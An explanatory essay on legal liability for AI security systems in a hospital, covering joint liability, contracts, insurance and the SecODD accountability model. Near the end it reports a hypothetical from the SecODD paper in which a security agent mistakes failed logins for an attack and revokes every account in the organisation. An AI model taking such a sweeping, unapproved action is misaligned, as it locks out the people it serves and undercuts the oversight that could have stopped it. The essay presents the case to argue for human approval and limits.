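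The experts had in mind heavy machines that move among the public, such as delivery and cleaning robots. A patrol robot would probably qualify, but a fixed face reader would not. Bertolini and Episcopo, in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that the line between high and low risk could create legal uncertainty. A fast car park barrier, for example, is fixed in place but can still injure someone.

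Much of the disagreement disappears when different parties take on different duties. The hospital can explain the decision to the visitor, because it chose the system and the visitor knows where to find it. The vendor can repair the software, which only it controls. If the hospital has better insurance, it can compensate the visitor first and then recover the money from whoever could have prevented the error at the lowest cost. If the hospital always bore the final cost because it was richer, the vendor would have less reason to test its updates.

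### One party or all of them?

When several parties are liable for the same harm, European legal systems usually make them jointly liable, according to the Expert Group. The victim can demand the full amount from any of them, and that party then seeks contributions from the others.

Suppose a robot injures a hospital visitor, who is owed £30,000. A court holds the hospital 50% responsible, the robot's vendor 30% and the integrator 20%, but the vendor is bankrupt. If each party owed only its own share, the visitor would lose £9,000. Under joint liability, the visitor can collect all £30,000 from the hospital. The hospital can recover £6,000 from the integrator and may have to bear the vendor's £9,000 itself. This is hard on the hospital, but unlike the visitor, it could have checked the vendor's finances.

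The experts would extend joint liability to some cases where the victim cannot prove which company caused the harm. In their example, a smart alarm fails to alert the police during a burglary. Three companies supplied parts of the system under contracts with each other. If the homeowner can show that the fault lay with one of the three, but not which, all three would be liable unless they could show that their system was not the cause. Otherwise, suppliers might split a product into parts to make the cause harder to find.

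An ordinary internet provider would not normally belong to this group. Two vendors whose products a hospital's integrator happened to connect would probably not belong either, unless they marketed those products together.

The alternative is to name one answerable party. Bertolini (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, proposes that whoever can best control and manage a risk should be liable even without fault, as a "single entry point for litigation". Bertolini's 2025 study of the same title again recommends a single responsible operator, this time for high-risk AI. A victim would then not have to find out which company did what. But if the law let the victim sue only that party and it had no money, the victim would get nothing.

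A hospital can combine the two approaches by promising to handle every complaint and pay valid claims first, without asking visitors to give up their right to sue anyone else. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that paying compensation gives little incentive to a company that can easily afford it, so somebody also needs a duty to fix the cause.

### A hospital with three systems

Suppose a hospital has a face recognition door for staff, a camera at the public entrance used to identify people who have attacked staff, and a robot that patrols at night. One vendor supplies the software for the door and the camera, and another rents out the robot. An integrator connected the systems, and a contractor employs the guards.

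A hospital needs a different watchlist rule than a supermarket does. A man who hit a nurse last year may come back with a heart attack, so guards should escort him to a doctor instead of turning him away.

Leila, a new doctor, arrives for her first night shift on Monday at 19:50. The door lost its connection on Saturday and the personnel department registered her on Sunday, so the door is still using a list without her name. It rejects her twice. Nobody answers the intercom, and she reaches her ward 25 minutes late. The integrator had promised to respond to faults within four hours, but did nothing after receiving a fault message on Saturday.

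The integrator could have repaired the connection, but the hospital could also have fitted a keypad as a second way in, so the hospital should recover only part of any cost from the integrator. If a patient was harmed because Leila was late, the hospital must also answer to the patient, and the door's failure does not excuse it.

Tomasz comes to see his mother at a hospital the morning after the software vendor has installed a new algorithm. The algorithm gives higher match scores than the old one, but the vendor did not tell the hospital, which left its alert threshold unchanged. The camera sends an alert, a guard wrongly confirms the match, and Tomasz spends 20 minutes in a locked side room.

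The hospital owes Tomasz an explanation because it chose to use the camera and wrote the rules for the guards. It can suspend the alerts at once, while the vendor restores the old algorithm. If he sues for false imprisonment, the hospital and the guard contractor may be liable. The vendor should contribute because of the unannounced update, although it did not tell anyone to lock him in a room.

**An intruder admitted.** At 02:10 the staff door misidentifies a stranger as a porter and lets him in. The robot detects him in a corridor but doesn't stop him, because the integrator has set it to ignore anyone the door has just admitted. He steals drugs and injures a nurse.

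Both vendors can truthfully say that their products worked as described, since neither promised a perfect record. The integrator's rule made the combination much weaker because it makes the robot ignore everyone the door wrongly admits. Suppose the door admits one stranger in 200, and the robot on its own would miss one intruder in 10. If their errors were independent without the rule, adding it would raise the rate at which strangers get past both from one in 2,000 attempts to one in 200.

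The integrator should pay much of the cost, unless the hospital asked for the rule because the robot kept challenging tired nurses. The intruder is also liable but probably cannot pay.

| | Doctor locked out | Visitor wrongly stopped | Intruder admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who explains? | Hospital, to Leila and any patient affected | Hospital, to Tomasz | Hospital, to the nurse |
| Who repairs? | Integrator restores the connection, and the hospital adds a keypad | Vendor restores the old algorithm, and the contractor retrains the guard | Integrator removes the rule, and the hospital requires a card at night |
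| Who pays first? | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital or its insurer |
| Who contributes afterwards? | Integrator, for missing its deadline | Vendor, for the unannounced update, and the contractor, if the guard broke the rules | Integrator, unless the hospital asked for the rule |
| Who may switch the system off? | Control-room supervisor, who lets staff use cards instead | Duty manager, who suspends the alerts | Security manager, who stops the robot and posts a guard |

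None of the people in the last row should need a vendor's permission, and each needs a deputy on every shift.

### What to put in the contracts

The hospital can collect the contributions in the table only if its contracts and the law allow it. The most useful contract term would require a named person at the hospital to give written approval, with a reason, before anyone changes a threshold or connects two systems. That record would have shown who wanted the robot to ignore people. Watchlist entries change too often for one person to approve them all, so two trained employees could approve each entry and the named person could review the whole list every three months.

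The vendor could give the hospital 14 days' notice of **updates**, say how it expects scores to change, and let the hospital test the new version and go back to the old one. An urgent security fix cannot wait 14 days, but the vendor can still tell the hospital the same day.

Each company should also give the hospital access to the relevant **logs** within, say, two working days, and preserve them as soon as someone complains. The Expert Group proposes that if a log is missing, or a victim cannot get reasonable access to it, the court should presume whatever the log was needed to prove, unless the other side disproves it. The hospital could put a similar rule in its contracts, so that if the vendor could not produce its version history, for example, the hospital could presume that an update had caused the extra alerts.

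An **indemnity** is a promise to reimburse someone for a loss. Each party could give one for what it controls: the vendor for its updates, the integrator for its settings, the contractor for its guards and the hospital for its watchlist and rules. The hospital should check that the vendor's usual liability cap does not apply to the indemnity.

An indemnity protects the hospital only if the company can pay, so the contracts should require **insurance**. Suppose a guard contractor with £200,000 in the bank has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing a £2 million injury. The average cost is £4,000 a year, but the contractor could not pay the £2 million claim. An insurer might cover it for £6,000 a year. The hospital should read the policy, because one that covers physical injuries may not cover wrongful detention, discrimination or privacy claims.

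Finally, every entrance and the robot should display a **single contact for complaints**. Whoever answers should open a case, preserve the records and reply on the hospital's behalf, without sending the visitor to another company. A contact like this would have spared Warren Rajah from proving his identity to Facewatch.

The hospital can find what the contracts have missed by mapping who has to do what, and with which resources, as Ryan and colleagues recommend. They build on an earlier method of asking, for each link, what would happen if something came early, late or never. If notice of an update comes late, the hospital has no time to test the update. If the fault message about Leila's door never reaches anyone, she stays outside. An overseer of the kind Thompson proposes could repeat this exercise after every major change.

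### A model from computer security

Computer security has a similar problem with AI agents that block attacks on their own and sometimes block legitimate users. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts an idea from self-driving cars, whose makers define the conditions in which the car may drive itself. Under SecODD, an organisation defines which systems and data an agent may access, when, and what it may do to them.

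After a failure, investigators check whether the agent stayed within these limits, whether a qualified person could have stopped it in time, and whether anyone had rehearsed undoing its action. They also look at each party's role, authority, duties and evidence, and ask who could have prevented or detected the failure.

| What failed | Who answers in SecODD | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| The limits, the logging or the installation of updates | Deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the agent | The hospital set no maximum age for a door's local list |
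| A model, policy or set of instructions that an update made unsafe | Vendor | The new algorithm raised Tomasz's score |
| The delivery of evidence | Infrastructure provider | A cloud company lost the door's logs |

Kang and colleagues also suggest a score for how strongly a failure counts against the deployer:

*L* = *αO* + *β*(1 − *P*) + *γS*

*O* is 1 if the action was outside the limits and 0 otherwise. *P* is the probability that a qualified person could have overruled the machine in time. *S* is 1 if one of seven safety conditions, such as testing or tamper-evident logging, failed and 0 otherwise. The organisation or its regulator has to choose the weights *α*, *β* and *γ*.

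Suppose the hospital had allowed its door to refuse people only if its list was less than 12 hours old. The door was then outside its limits when it refused Leila, so *O* is 1. If the control room answers three out of four calls in time, *P* is 0.75. With all the weights set to 1 and no failed safety condition, *L* is 1 + 0.25 + 0 = 1.25. With an up-to-date list, *L* would have been 0.25 for the same unanswered call. The score is meant to guide an investigation, not to calculate damages, and it leaves out how much the integrator contributed.

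In one of the paper's two imagined failures, a clock runs wrong after maintenance and valid login codes stop working. An agent mistakes the failed logins for an attack and revokes every account in the organisation. The researchers recommend that no agent should have this power by default and that two people should approve such a step. A hospital should apply the same limits to any software that can cancel all its staff's access at once. But the researchers have not tested SecODD in a working security team, so nobody knows whether investigators would agree on who had failed.

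The model also fits a hospital imperfectly. It has no separate role for the integrator, whose rule let the intruder past the robot. It relies heavily on undoing mistakes. A technician can restore a blocked account in minutes, but nobody can return the 20 minutes Tomasz lost or undo the nurse's injury. Switching a system off is also less safe in a building. When a computer security agent stops, staff can take over from their desks, but a door that stops working is still either open or shut, and a robot that stops in a corridor may block a patient's bed.
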